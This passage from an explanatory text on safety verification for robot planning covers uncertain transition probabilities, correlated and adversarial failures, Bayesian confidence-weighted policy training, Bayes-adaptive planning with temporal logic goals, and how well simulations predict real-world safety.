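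0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.5

If the opponent can choose a separate rate between 0.1 and 0.3 at each place, it picks 0.3 where the move must work and 0.1 where it must fail. The probability drops to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, which no single rate could produce.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) presents a method that uses such links. It computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, then keeps only the parameter values that fit all the intervals at once. This gave substantially tighter estimates from the same data than treating the intervals separately. Finding the best policy against one shared choice of parameter values is NP-hard in general, so the method gives the opponent slightly more freedom than it really has. This keeps the guarantee valid but makes it more cautious.

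Sometimes no parameter value fits all the data. Suppose an engineer assumes that moves fail at rate θ on concrete and 2θ on gravel. The robot fails 20 times in 400 moves on concrete and 100 times in 400 on gravel. The concrete data imply that θ is between about 0.03 and 0.08, while the gravel data imply that it is between about 0.10 and 0.15. These ranges don't overlap, which would be unlikely if the assumption were right, so the engineer should doubt it. Computing a separate interval for each surface's failure rate, without relating the two rates, would not have revealed the problem.

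### Failures that come together

A simulator can have the right average failure rate and still give the wrong satisfaction probability, because real failures often share a cause. A loose wheel or a dirty sensor, for example, may affect every move in a run. Suppose that in one model, collisions occur independently with probability q at each step. In another, a run has probability q of containing a fault that causes a collision at every step, and otherwise has no collisions. Both models give the same average number of collisions.

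| Collision rate q | Independent collisions | All-or-nothing fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

At a rate of 0.2, the average is two collisions per run, and independent collisions often exceed the limit by one or two. The fault causes the same average, but all its collisions occur in a fifth of the runs. At 0.1, independent collisions seldom reach three, but the fault still breaks the limit in every run in which it occurs. Independent collisions break the limit more often than the fault does only when the rate is above about 0.13.

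At low failure rates, assuming that collisions are independent badly underestimates the risk of a violation. At a rate of 0.01, the fault causes a violation in 1 percent of runs, nearly 90 times as often as independent collisions do. The difference appears in the number of collisions per run but not in the number per step. At a rate of 0.1, about 35 runs in 100 have no collisions if collisions are independent, compared with 90 in 100 under the fault.

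An unknown failure rate also makes failures within a run correlated. Under the belief Beta(3, 9), a failure early in a run raises the probability of a high rate, and so of further failures. This is why drawing one rate per run gave a different result from drawing one per move.

### Failures caused by an opponent

Random failures occur without regard to the plan, but someone who wants the plan to fail can choose the worst moment. The plan traced in earlier sections succeeds 94 percent of the time when each move fails with probability 0.1, which is one failure per run on average. An attacker who could reverse just one move would choose the second, and the plan would then fail every time on that map.

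An average over random runs therefore gives no protection against an attacker. Past failure rates don't help much either, because the attacker can behave well during testing. A planner has to treat the failures as the opponent's choices. If the opponent can reverse k more moves, and the agent sees its state before each move, backward induction becomes

Wₜ(s, k) = maxₐ min [Wₜ₊₁(next(s, a), k), Wₜ₊₁(next(s, ā), k − 1)]

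When k is zero, only the first term in the brackets applies. The minimum replaces the average over outcomes, and each value is 1 if the agent can always stay within the limit, and 0 otherwise. For a fixed ten-move plan, there are only 56 ways to reverse at most two moves, so a program can test them all. The plan of ten "down" moves passes this test on any map, because each reversal causes at most one collision.

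Random simulation is a poor way to look for attacks. If the only dangerous pattern is three particular failures and each move fails with probability 0.01, the pattern appears in about one run in a million.

### Using confidence to train a policy

Bayesian checks can also guide the search for a policy. In the method of Belzner and Wirsing, whose separate checks of frozen policies appeared earlier, the learner's confidence determines what it tries to improve. The policy is a small neural network. In each round, the program makes 20 slightly altered copies, runs each once, and shifts the network towards the copies with the best scores. The score is

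λ × reward − (1 − λ) × cost

where the cost counts breaches of the safety rule, and the program scales both quantities so that they are comparable. Let c be the probability, according to all the runs so far, that the policy satisfies the rule often enough. With a required confidence of 0.98, the weight is

λ = max(0, c − 0.98) / 0.02

If c is 0.98 or less, the learner works only on safety. At c = 0.99 it gives reward and safety equal weight, and as c approaches 1 it concentrates on reward.

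Belzner and Wirsing tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the agent had to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible but could come too close at most once or, in another version, four times. This rule had to hold in 85 percent of runs. After 60,000 training runs, the success rate was slightly above 85 percent, and stricter rules led to lower rewards. Some of the resulting policies could still break the requirement, because following the particle closely conflicts with staying safe. In the second task, the moving-obstacle task mentioned earlier, the agent easily exceeded the required 90 percent, because a quick route to the target also leaves less time for collisions.

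They also tried a version that used the observed success rate instead of the confidence. It was safer than necessary and earned less reward, whereas using the observed failure rate in the 2017 experiment made the program too lenient. The weights explain the difference. With an observed success rate of 87 percent, the alternative version sets λ to (0.87 − 0.85)/0.15, or 0.13, however many runs support it. After 8,700 successes in 10,000 runs, the Bayesian version sets λ almost to 1. The two versions therefore differ in how strongly they pursue safety as well as in how they handle uncertainty.

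This method's confidence level applies to the policy's success rate in the environment that supplies the runs. If that environment is a simulator with the wrong failure rate, the learner can assign high confidence to an unsafe policy.

### Planning to learn the failure rate

An agent that can observe its own failures can update its belief about its failure rate. Suppose the rate is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The agent's first move has an even chance of going the wrong way. If it tries one move where neither outcome is dangerous, the result makes one rate nine times as likely as the other. If the agent then reverses its actions when 0.9 is the more likely rate, the chance that its next move goes the wrong way falls from 0.5 to 0.18. A planner can account for the value of the trial move only if it models how the belief will change.

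A *Bayes-adaptive* MDP does this by making the belief part of the state. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, add a third component, which records progress through a temporal logic formula. Their method chooses each action by tree search:

1. Draw a model of the environment from the current belief.
2. Simulate actions in that model, updating the belief and the progress through the formula at every step.
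3. Stop early with a value of zero if the formula can no longer be satisfied.
4. After many simulations, carry out the best first action and update the belief with the real outcome.

The planner also gives a small reward for each intermediate step towards satisfying the formula. Otherwise the agent would get no reward until it had completed the whole task.

Hau and Abate compared the method with a learner that builds no model, on a 10 × 10 grid where moves can slip:

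| Task | Bayes-adaptive | No model | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal | 99.3% | 98.1% | 200 and 200 |
| Reach two goals in order, avoid unsafe cells | 99.4% | 96.8% | 75 and 125 |
| Reach three goals in order | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75 and 125 |
| Keep visiting two goals | 4.54 rounds | 3.94 rounds | 300 and 400 |

In two tasks that involved balancing a pole on a cart, both methods reached the maximum score, but the Bayes-adaptive method again needed fewer episodes. However, it runs a tree search before each action, which adds computation that the episode count doesn't include.

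Tracking the formula mattered most. On the task with three goals, an older Bayes-adaptive planner that did not track it succeeded only 7.8 percent of the time after the same number of episodes. Without the small intermediate rewards, the new method succeeded 5.7 percent of the time after 75 episodes and needed 175 to converge.

The agent still has to make mistakes to learn. On the task with unsafe cells, it committed an average of 21.5 violations in 40 training episodes. A cautious version takes the second-best action when the chosen one is too likely to lead straight to an unsafe cell. This lowered the average to 18.7, about 13 percent fewer, but the results varied between repetitions by about as much as the difference. The cautious version also does not check whether the second-best action is safer. The planner maximises its average performance over the belief, so it can still accept a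 high risk under a plausible but unlikely model.

### How well simulations predict real safety

A distribution over the failure rate helps only if the rest of the simulator is right. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Recent experiments suggest that simulations predict some results far better than others.

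*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot arms on household tasks with safety rules written in temporal logic. The study covered three control policies and two kinds of task, and compared twelve combinations of policy and conditions, with 30 runs of each in simulation and 30 on a real arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of accident happened in both settings, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, but their frequency in simulation did not predict their frequency on the real arm.

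The study is small, and the low correlation has several possible causes. With 30 runs, a violation rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In the main simulated tests, no policy broke the rules on one of the two kinds of task, so there may have been little variation to predict. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones.

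Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, studied individual failures. They altered small regions of the camera images used to steer a wheeled robot and checked whether it left its track. They tried 60 alterations on the real robot and compared each result with two simulated runs.

| | Real robot failed | Real robot stayed on track |
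|---|---|---|
| **Simulated failure** | 58 | 3 |
| **No simulated failure** | 28 | 31 |

The real robot failed 95 percent of the time when the simulation showed a failure, and 47 percent of the time when it showed none. Some of the difference between the simulated and real results probably comes from the tracks, since the real one had tighter turns. The search had also selected alterations likely to cause trouble, so the percentages would not apply to ordinary driving. Still, the simulation gave good evidence of real problems but weak evidence of safety.

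A robot can avoid some of these errors if its safety mechanism does not depend on the unreliable measurements. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot used a position tracker to find its goal, but its safety shield used only a laser scanner. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 real runs and never collided. Without it, the robot reached the goal equally often but collided in 28 percent of runs. When the tracker reported a wrong position, the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles. But 18 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

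Real runs are the most direct check on a simulator. By the earlier calculation, 29 real runs without a violation are enough for a lenient threshold of 0.9 at 95 percent confidence, but a threshold of 0.999 requires 2,995, which may be more than a robot or its surroundings can withstand.
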